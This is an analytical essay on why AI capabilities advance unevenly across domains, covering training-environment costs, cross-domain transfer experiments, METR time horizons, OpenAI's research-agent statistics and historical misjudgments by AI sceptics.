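A domain can get little training, even if work in it is easy to check, when nobody wants to pay for it. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 for a single training task, and about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. The computing to train on one task may cost another $2,400. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments like these in the year after September 2025.

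Mathematics was an early training domain partly because it needs only questions and answers, not simulated software. The growth since then has been in office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building spreadsheets. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Literary fiction is less valuable to them than office work and harder to quantify. Another founder said that mathematics tasks were easy to make but that training on them didn't transfer as well to other abilities, which would be a good reason for developers to buy fewer of them.

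### Difficulty for machines

*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that present abilities are a bad guide to which tasks AI will master next. Erdil accepts that extrapolation works for tasks that models can already do to some extent. For tasks they can't do at all, he thinks forecasters should ask how hard those tasks are for a machine.

Erdil starts from the human brain, which proves that a certain amount of computing, training data and time is enough to learn any task people can do. He estimated that developers already had enough computing and, for most tasks, enough data, but lacked a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. By Moravec's argument, the brain's algorithm is best at seeing and moving, so machines should catch up first on other tasks where data is plentiful. In March 2025, Erdil therefore expected scientific reasoning to be relatively exposed to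 automation, although an influential study of jobs had treated scientific skill as a barrier to it.

AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit his prediction, but they fit the explanation based on checkable answers equally well. The two differ on fiction and simulated robot control. Written language is recent in evolutionary terms and text is abundant, but nobody can check a story automatically. Controlling a body is an ancient skill, but a program can check whether a simulated robot did the job. In late 2026, fiction still lagged, while Fable 5.2 had just made a large gain in simulated robot control. Two cases can't settle the matter, and real robots are harder to train than simulated ones, but these results suggest that having a good grader can matter more than how old a skill is in evolutionary terms.

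### Training on mathematics alone

The best-known transfer experiment is by Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that many had improved at mathematics but not elsewhere. To find out why, they trained copies of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. One copy learned to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions, while the other learned through reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer.

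| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained by reinforcement learning also improved at coding. Imitation pushes a model towards another model's wording, token by token, and this changed its outputs on unrelated tasks. Reinforcement learning selects among the model's own attempts, so it changes those outputs less. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) found a similar contrast when training a smaller model to find counterexamples to false theorems. Imitation left the model's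 score on primary-school word problems at about 82–83%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 88%.

Some figures in the table measure something other than ability. HaluEval uses yes-or-no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2.3% has probably stopped answering in a form that can be graded.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later used the same mathematics data on the same Qwen model and found less transfer. Coding improved by 6 points, and following instructions got worse by 7. On a planning benchmark, Huan and colleagues scored the untrained model at 10.7 and the later study scored it at 54.3, but both scored the trained model at about 66. The measured gain from the same training was therefore either about 55 points or about 12, depending on how the researchers had tested the untrained model.

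Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, an open model from Google, and several of the effects reversed. Mathematics training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, but it had the opposite effects on Gemma. The difference may be due more to the stage of training than to the model family. Gemma had already been through post-training, while the Qwen model had not. Gemma gained only 2 points on the main mathematics test, so it had little new skill to transfer.

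### Which domains benefit from training elsewhere?

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 problems from one of four domains and tested it on all four. The logic problems were about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie, and the puzzles came from a collection of 36 types. The table shows the gains in percentage points.

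| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Each of the four kinds of training improved mathematics by a similar amount, but only logic training improved logic much. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had found the same pattern with six domains and two larger models. Mathematics, coding and science improved after training on other domains, while logic, reading tables and predicting a program's output mostly needed training on those specific tasks.

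Both teams suggest that pre-training explains the difference. The model was pre-trained on a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice at reasoning brings out what it learned, whereas it has to learn knights and knaves puzzles from scratch. This fits the fact that reinforcement learning depends on occasional early successes. However, neither team measured how much of each domain was in the models' pre-training data.

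The first two columns of the table probably exaggerate transfer. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. The model began at around 10% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training, so it was most likely learning to give its answer in the required form. In mathematics, the highest final score was 66.3%, but *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 71.6% for the same model on the same 500 problems before any training.

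Yin and colleagues tested causes more carefully in their own experiment, varying the training questions and the grader separately and using 5,000 prompts each time.

| Training questions and grader | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

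In one experiment, training on chat requests without answer keys improved mathematics and coding about as much as training on mathematics did. But mathematics training improved conversation only about half as much as chat training did, even with the same reward model. The AI judge that scored the conversations may give high scores to some of the same features as the reward model, but a similar gap remained on a second test that discounts length and formatting. The experiment did not include fiction.

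Transfer is weakest when a model has to act in an unfamiliar environment. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents in one of five simulated settings, including an online shop and a household. The larger of their two models gained an average of 41 points in the setting used for training and 3.4 points in the other four. Training in a simple grid world cut the model's score in the shop from 29 to 10. Yet when they trained it only on easy shopping tasks, its score on hard shopping tasks rose by 60 points. Knowing how the shop worked seems to have mattered much more than practising tasks of the right difficulty.

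### Why would training make another ability worse?

Cheng, Huang and colleagues offer a theory of why training in one domain can help or harm performance in another. They treat answering a problem as picking a strategy and then carrying it out. In their theory, when a new problem looks to the model like the training problems, the model becomes more likely to use the strategies that worked in training, whether or not they suit the new problem.

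Suppose an untrained model picks algebra 40% of the time, exhaustive search 30%, pattern-spotting 20% and a diagram 10%, and that training favours algebra and search. In the idealised version of the theory, the model drops the other two strategies and keeps the ratio between algebra and search the same. Its chance of picking the right strategy then rises from 30% to 30/70, or about 43%, on a new task that only search can solve, and falls from 10% to zero on a task that needs a diagram.

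Real training is less drastic, but it does narrow the range of strategies a model uses. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained model, though it might have appeared with more attempts.

The theory also makes sense of a surprising result in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), where a model trained only on puzzles improved at hard mathematics. The share of olympiad-level problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. Puzzles and mathematics both reward searching, checking and going back to try something else.

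The order of training also matters. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model that learned science and then mathematics lost 13 points in science, while one that learned them in the opposite order gained slightly. Training on mathematics, science and logic together avoided most of the damage and raised the logic score from 88% to 95%. A developer can therefore turn harmful transfer into helpful transfer by mixing the same data differently, so it is risky to treat any of these numbers as a fixed relationship between two domains.

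### Where did progress speed up?

If developers' training explains the unevenness, progress should have accelerated most in the domains they trained on. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested for acceleration on four measures: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, time horizons from the evaluation group METR, a combined mathematics index, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results.

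Progress had accelerated on the first three measures but not on WeirdML. Two straight lines, one for models that reason at length and one for those that don't, fitted the three measures best overall, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Epoch AI warned that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and that other work may not have sped up in the same way.

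The exception is informative because WeirdML also requires models to write code. It gives them only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. If these conditions explain the exception, "coding" is too broad a label for what improved. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a modest acceleration.

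### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would each produce the high correlations between benchmarks. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise that one ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities at different tasks are independent. Models get better at all of them because customers want all of them, and developers pay for each improvement separately.

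Abilities that nobody is paying to improve get better anyway in the deep world but stall in the contingent one. In the deep world, buying special data for each industry is therefore mostly a waste of money. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent view, partly because the "Claudiness" component seemed to reflect Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, and partly because developers spend so much on specialised tasks. It concedes that developers might spend this money even if the training generalises well.

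The transfer experiments are a more direct test because the researchers know exactly what training each model received. If the links between domains were purely deep, every kind of training in Yang and colleagues' table would have helped every domain, and if they were purely contingent, each kind would have affected only its own domain. The mathematics column looks deep, and the logic and puzzle columns look contingent.

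Training in one domain may help another partly because both use the same abilities. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) identified the roughly 1% of certain parameters that mattered most for each of ten basic abilities, set them to zero, and measured how much benchmark scores fell. Most benchmarks depended on several abilities, and coding tests depended on the widest range. A test of mathematical word problems relied more on stored knowledge than on quantitative reasoning. If this holds for larger models, training one ability should help every domain that uses it, but a domain that needs several abilities won't improve much if the others stay weak.

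The evidence favours a mixture of the two worlds. Pre-training builds broad abilities that almost any later training can bring out, and reinforcement learning then adds narrower gains, on tasks closer to those it trained on. The main doubt is whether this holds at larger scale, because these experiments used models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and often only a few thousand problems, far less than the leading developers use. Training at the developers' scale may generalise better, as Fable 5.2's reported gains on unfamiliar robot tasks suggest.

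Even if models improve across many domains only because developers train them on tasks from each one, progress needn't be slow. Epoch AI sees no limit in principle to adding more tasks to the training data. Progress would stay broad for as long as developers could afford to keep adding them.

### Will the gaps close?

Toner thinks AI could keep improving and still be bad at important things for a long time. She points to the difficulty of checking some kinds of work, and to context that nobody can easily give a model. For example, a colleague of hers manages grants at a university, which involves several awkward websites, partly outdated guidance, and knowing whom to call for an exception. Other jobs expose a model to people trying to trick it, which is a much bigger problem for an army than for a research team. Much supposedly mental work also has a physical side. Toner's husband is a chemist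 who builds his own equipment, and she doubts an adviser on a video call could replace a colleague with decades of experience in the lab.

These are reasons to expect delays, and Toner doesn't claim that any of the tasks is impossible for AI. She wants people to pay more attention to the order in which AI gains abilities, because a society where AI can do mathematics but not manage grants will change differently from one where it learns both at once.

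Broader training seems to make the gaps in a model's abilities smaller without removing them. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on automatically generated environments, and its average score rose by 0.63 in unseen environments of a similar kind and by 0.24 and 0.16 in two less similar groups. The model also became somewhat better at planning trips and using software tools that had no part in its training. *Gym-V* (2026) reports that for tasks with images, too, training on a wide range of environments transferred, while narrow training could do harm. In both cases, the benefit shrank as the new tasks became less like the training tasks.

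Toner also describes a bolder reply, which she concedes might be right, that AI will soon automate AI research and can then fix whatever it is still bad at. Automated researchers could make training tasks cheaper, and Barber and Denain's interviewees said their main difficulty was producing enough tasks without losing quality. Developers also closed weak spots quickly in 2026, which shows how fast a gap can disappear once they can measure it.

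But some feedback, such as whether a business strategy worked, can take years to arrive, and neither cheaper tasks nor more AI researchers would speed it up. Automated research would get around this only by finding a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, as people do. In Erdil's account, this is the missing algorithm. An early sign of it would be better transfer in experiments like Xi and colleagues', where training improved performance by 41 points in one environment but only 3.4 in the others.

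## Does progress in coding carry over to research and other work?

Progress in coding partly carries over to other work. In most domains where researchers have measured the rate of progress, models have improved about as quickly as in coding, though from very different starting levels. The evidence on research is more mixed. Agents now finish many well-defined research tasks by themselves, but they are still poor at choosing what to study and at judging whether a result is any good, and either weakness can hold up a whole project.

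### What a time horizon measures

Comparing rates of progress across domains requires a unit that means much the same thing in each, and METR uses human working time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define a model's 50% time horizon as how long people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks that ranged from one second to 16 hours, and gave the same tasks to the models. A model with a two-hour horizon may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

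METR fits a curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time people need for the task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%. In the original data β averaged roughly 0.6, so each doubling of a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.8. At that slope, a model with a two-hour horizon completes 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks. To reach 80%, tasks must be as short as about 24 minutes, and to reach 99%, about 36 seconds. The horizon is therefore much longer than the tasks anyone could safely hand over without checking the results.

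Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and perhaps every four months from 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, which analyzes METR's revised estimates from early 2026, finds that horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same rate for METR's November 2026 update. By then, GPT-6 Astra had a horizon of about a working week.

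The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than their level. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grew with task length would be more serious. It could arise if METR's harder tasks went to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

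Long tasks are also scarce. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, a range in which METR had just 14 tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. We can't learn much about a single model from such an imprecise estimate, although a long series of them can still show a trend.

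### Horizons in other domains

All those tasks involved software or research. To find out whether other domains followed a similar trend, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, without rerunning most of them. Where only an overall score was public, it assumed a β of 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score, given how long each task takes people. Some of the human times were educated guesses, and those for one set of mathematics problems came from a METR researcher who timed himself.

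| Domain | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's self-driving software) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

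Progress in coding was fairly typical of progress in intellectual work that is easy to grade. Computer use was improving at a similar rate from a far lower level, and driving was improving several times more slowly. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

Suppose that models have a time horizon of 100 minutes in coding and two minutes in operating a computer, and that both horizons double every four months. The coding horizon will stay 50 times longer. But 50 is only 5.6 doublings, so models will reach any given horizon in operating a computer about 23 months after they reach it in coding. METR likewise put the lag at about two years. For someone who wants to know when a model will be able to do a particular job, a two-year lag is much less discouraging than a fiftyfold gap.

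METR couldn't tell in 2025 whether domains with short time horizons would catch up or stagnate, because its study included very few of them. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 89.3% on a later version of OSWorld, the study's main computer-use test, which suggests that computer use has at least kept improving. The original weakness may have been partly superficial, since the OSWorld paper attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

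A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, which is mostly not the case for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on clips under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, the model would fall to 50% only on videos of more than 1,000 minutes, a figure that is almost useless as a measure of its ability. Longer programming tasks usually require more steps, which give a model more chances to fail, but answering a question about a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps.

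The relationship between how long a task takes people and whether a model succeeds at it can also disappear as models improve. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the time people took predicted which questions weak models got wrong, but not which ones the strongest models got wrong. On a set of freelance programming jobs, the success of OpenAI's o1 had no significant relationship with what clients had paid.

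The study's most important omission is work such as management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Its benchmarks barely test the skills these jobs require. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, and therefore easy to train on. For this reason, METR expects real tasks in the same domains to be harder, but it doesn't know whether AI performance on them lags by a fixed factor or improves more slowly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

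### Can rates in two domains be compared?

Statements like "writing is improving half as fast as coding" assume that ability in both domains can be measured on a scale with equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has such a scale. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't call them 50% better. Similarly, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without measuring how much better it is.

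Time horizons have the same problem even though hours are real units, because the hours measure the tasks, and ability need not rise in proportion. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 one of about 12. Measured in hours, that step was bigger than all earlier AI progress combined, which Lewis takes as a sign that ability isn't linear in hours. The same step is only 1.3 doublings, which sounds more sensible, but counting in doublings is still a choice. Recent progress looks close to a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index and curves upwards on METR's chart. Lewis considers these essentially the same picture with the axis stretched differently.

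The tests add another distortion because their designers pick tasks that distinguish between current models. If newer benchmarks cover a narrower range of difficulty than older ones, the same improvement in a model produces a bigger jump in its score. Lewis suggests that this measurement artefact could explain why both the index and the time horizons appeared to rise faster in 2024. This possibility weakens the evidence for an acceleration, because the same flaw could have affected both measures.

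The objection doesn't affect rankings or dates, because stretching a scale changes neither the order of scores nor when a model crosses a fixed mark. We can still say that models passed the average tester on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026, or that they became able to do half of a set of four-hour tasks two years later in one domain than in another. We can also still use plain counts, such as the share of freelance projects that clients would accept. But we can't use these scales to calculate the ratio of two rates of improvement, or to conclude that ability in one domain is accelerating while ability in another is steady.

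How much a score matters also depends on the kind of work. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, for which only the last fraction of a percent may count, with scientific breakthroughs, for which even a low success rate could be transformative. A research project contains both kinds of work, because one good idea can make up for many bad ones but a single error in the analysis can spoil the result.

### How much AI research can agents do?

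AI research is the best place to check whether coding ability carries over, because it involves a lot of both coding and other work, and AI developers can observe it directly. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

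OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), on 18 November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the report estimated that agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

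These rates are surprisingly low next to METR's. GPT-6 Astra completes about half of METR's test tasks that take a person a week, while OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the real tasks that take an afternoon. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, because OpenAI's figures count only tasks the agents completed without a person stepping in, and its researchers may have used several different models. A gap is also to be expected because, according to METR, its human times are closer to those of a new hire or an outside contractor than to those of a professional who already knows the project. A task that takes a newcomer a week may take an experienced colleague a day.

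Coding agents' success rates vary a great deal by type of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Most people would call the second task coding, not the first. Writing that code probably takes longer than watching a training run, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a manager who assumed that models were excellent at coding but unreliable at other research work would have delegated the task more likely to fail.

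OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Such a change can raise the success rate even if the agents don't improve. Suppose that agents complete 70% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones throughout. If researchers learn to delegate sensibly, so that easy tasks rise from 20% to 60% of what they hand over, the overall success rate goes from 22% to 46%, which is almost exactly the improvement OpenAI measured.

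The figures could equally understate how much the models improved. OpenAI's September report found that researchers gave agents longer and more high-level tasks as the year went on, and these may also have been harder than earlier tasks in the same time band. OpenAI could separate improvements in the models from changes in the tasks by running old and new models on one fixed set of past tasks. Until it does, the doubling shows that researchers are getting more out of agents, but not how much of the gain comes from the models.

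In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop", meaning careless work produced in bulk. Yet their use of agents kept growing. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth of computing a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that top researchers used $23,000 worth a day. This spending shows that OpenAI finds the agents valuable, but not that research has sped up in proportion.

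METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks of clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (summarised by The Rundown AI). *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI assistance was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI assistance alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.9 × 0.8).

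This is by far the most direct evidence that AI's skill at coding is spreading to AI research as a whole, but it is weak. METR had no comparison group of Anthropic researchers working without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A figure like 1.9 is also a ratio of rates on a benchmark scale, so Lewis's objection applies to it. Because the benchmarks consist of clearly defined tasks, they can't show whether progress has sped up on tasks that aren't clearly defined.

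### METR's tests of judgment

METR's capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined the other kind of task. As before, models attempt a large set of tasks that people have also attempted, and difficulty is measured by how long people take. Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original set, and some that are more open-ended (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

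On tasks with checkable results, the exponential trend continued, but the models did worse on tasks that depended on judgment. When they designed new evaluations of AI systems, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor called the more creative tests a welcome change. The results did not surprise him, but he thinks a full understanding will need much more work.

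Two tasks are too few to establish how wide the gap is. The failure at designing an evaluation is the more informative of the two because such design is part of METR's own work, but a score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often people's designs would meet the same standard. The score also doesn't measure progress below the threshold. If models produced nonsense in 2025 and nearly useful designs in late 2026, they would have scored zero both times. The results therefore show that models' judgment is behind their coding, but not how quickly their judgment is improving.

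We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks had driven most of the gains. Lambert could still be right to worry that models lack something more general, and the two philosophical and research tasks differ enough from fiction to make that worry a little more serious.

### Which parts of research still rest with people?

Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results, and communicating them. OpenAI used this scheme to sort the text its agents produced in 2026. Every category grew between January and August, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

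That share probably understates the agents' influence on plans, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. It is less informative than OpenAI's direct description, in which people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. People also steer the agents during tasks. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

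People may keep some of these jobs for reasons other than the models' limitations. For example, a company may want a person to decide whether to deploy a system, even if a model would decide just as well, because somebody has to be responsible. So the division of labour between people and models at OpenAI is only a rough guide to what its models can do.

Coming up with ideas seems to be the part of research that is changing fastest. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pre-training for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. These are recollections about a few chosen ideas, and "helped to produce" doesn't specify how much Codex contributed. Still, they suggest that the present boundary between what people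 and AI contribute may not be permanent.

Academic scientists divide the work differently. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring a new direction, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. But when settling on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or assess it. They followed up on about a third of the work they asked for, and more often when a request needed greater expertise. All had enrolled in a plan for researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most of their colleagues.

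Checking results also takes people's time, and there is more to check as models produce more. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In an experimental science, finding a similar mistake could mean repeating the experiment.

### Why a high average doesn't automate a job

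In October 2026, Epoch AI tested models on work its staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standards it expects of people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). When an Epoch AI researcher tried earlier to automate his own job, AI failed every task.

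The two models satisfied about two-thirds of the marking scheme for the Epoch AI tasks, which doesn't mean they can do two-thirds of a job there. A chart that meets two-thirds of its requirements may be useless. The same models scored 18% and 21% on the Remote Labor Index, where a project counts only if the whole of it is good enough. Those projects are different and may be harder, but we would also expect a gap like this if a few failed steps could ruin otherwise good work.

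Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on nine of them and 30% of the time on the tenth. If the steps are independent and nobody repairs a failure, the model has a 27% chance of completing the job (0.99⁹ × 0.30).

| | Average success per step | Chance of completing the job |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 92% | 27% |
| The nine strong steps become perfect | 93% | 30% |
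| The weak step rises to 90% | 98% | 82% |

The average in the first row would be an excellent benchmark score. Perfecting the nine strong steps barely helps, though, because the job can't succeed more often than its weakest step. If coding is one of the strong steps and choosing a question is the weak one, even very large improvements in coding will barely change the project's chance of failing.

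The assumption of independence hardly matters here. The chance of completing the job could be as high as 30% if the model's failures tend to happen on the same projects, or as low as 21% if they never coincide.

The assumption that nobody repairs a failure matters far more. If a person does the weak step and always gets it right, the job succeeds 91% of the time and the model still does nine of the ten steps. A model can therefore be an excellent assistant long before it can be left to work alone, but the person has to know which step is weak, and the consultants with the brand case often didn't.

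A model can sometimes repair its own failures. If it can tell when the weak step has gone wrong and gets three independent attempts at it, its chance of succeeding at that step rises from 30% to 66%, and its chance of completing the job from 27% to 60%. Programmers' tests give this kind of signal within seconds, whereas a badly chosen research question may look reasonable for months. The same 30% success rate is therefore a smaller obstacle in coding than in research, even before accounting for any difference in training.

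Similarly, if a model speeds up only one part of the work, the other parts limit the overall gain. For this reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. Computing power may also become a bottleneck. In ordinary software development, *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) identifies human review as the next bottleneck.

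Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. The simplest explanation is that writing code is only one part of producing software. If coding took up about 36% of the work behind a release, and everything else took as long as before, making coding 2.8 times as fast would raise releases by 30%.

Developers may instead be making more changes that matter less, or putting more changes into each release. The 180% figure is also the largest effect in the study, not the typical one. But if the simple explanation is roughly right, a model that wrote all the code instantly would increase releases by no more than about 56%.

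## How have weak results in one domain misled sceptics?

If a model does one step of a job badly, that can hold up the whole job, so models' weaknesses are worth studying. Sceptics, meaning people who expect less from AI than the typical forecaster of the time, have found many of them. Some then concluded from a weakness at one task that AI could not become expert at another. In the best-known cases, the weakness was real and sometimes lasted for years, but AI still became expert at the other task.

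### Chess without general intelligence

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program would need general intelligence to beat everyone at chess, and that it would then be as temperamental as a person and might prefer to discuss poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside a system and see it as a whole.

The weakness he had in mind was the rigidity of computers, which at the time could fail completely because of one typing error. He connected this to chess by assuming that nobody could play at the highest level without the flexible intelligence people use for everything else. This was true of every great player up to then, but all of those players were human.

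IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and beat him in a full match the following year. Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the program could do nothing except produce extraordinarily good moves. It couldn't answer "elementary questions about chess", such as whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

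Davis thought Hofstadter was still right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won the 1996 match by stepping back and working out where Deep Blue was weak. Deep Blue then won the rematch, which undermined that example. Davis had allowed for that possibility and argued that the ability to abstract would remain immensely valuable outside chess, but this is a much weaker claim than that a chess champion needs it.

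Hofstadter at first responded to computer chess by changing his view of chess rather than his view of computers. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't," he said in a February 1996 New York Times report, which The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now thought music and literature were beyond computers because they required a soul. By 2023, programs had beaten the best Go players, learned to translate and begun to write poetry. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that his core beliefs were collapsing. He had once expected that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind.

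### Miscounted letters

Most 2024 models miscounted letters about half the time, according to *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026). The standard example was the number of r's in "strawberry". VentureBeat's *The strawberrry problem* drew the broad conclusion that language models "might not be able to 'think' or logically reason". It advised developers to have a model write a short program whenever a task needed counting or logic.

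The conclusion follows only if the ability to count letters reflects general reasoning ability. In people it more or less does, since anyone who can prove theorems can also count the letters in a word. A model may fail for a much narrower reason, such as receiving text as tokens rather than individual letters. Xu and Ma (2025), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, list tokenization, architecture and training data among the popular explanations. Yank-Jacobs doubts the tokenization explanation because "strawberry" is such a common word that its tokens should be familiar however it is split. Whatever the cause, miscounting letters is evidence about a model's mathematics only if mathematics depends on the same missing ability.

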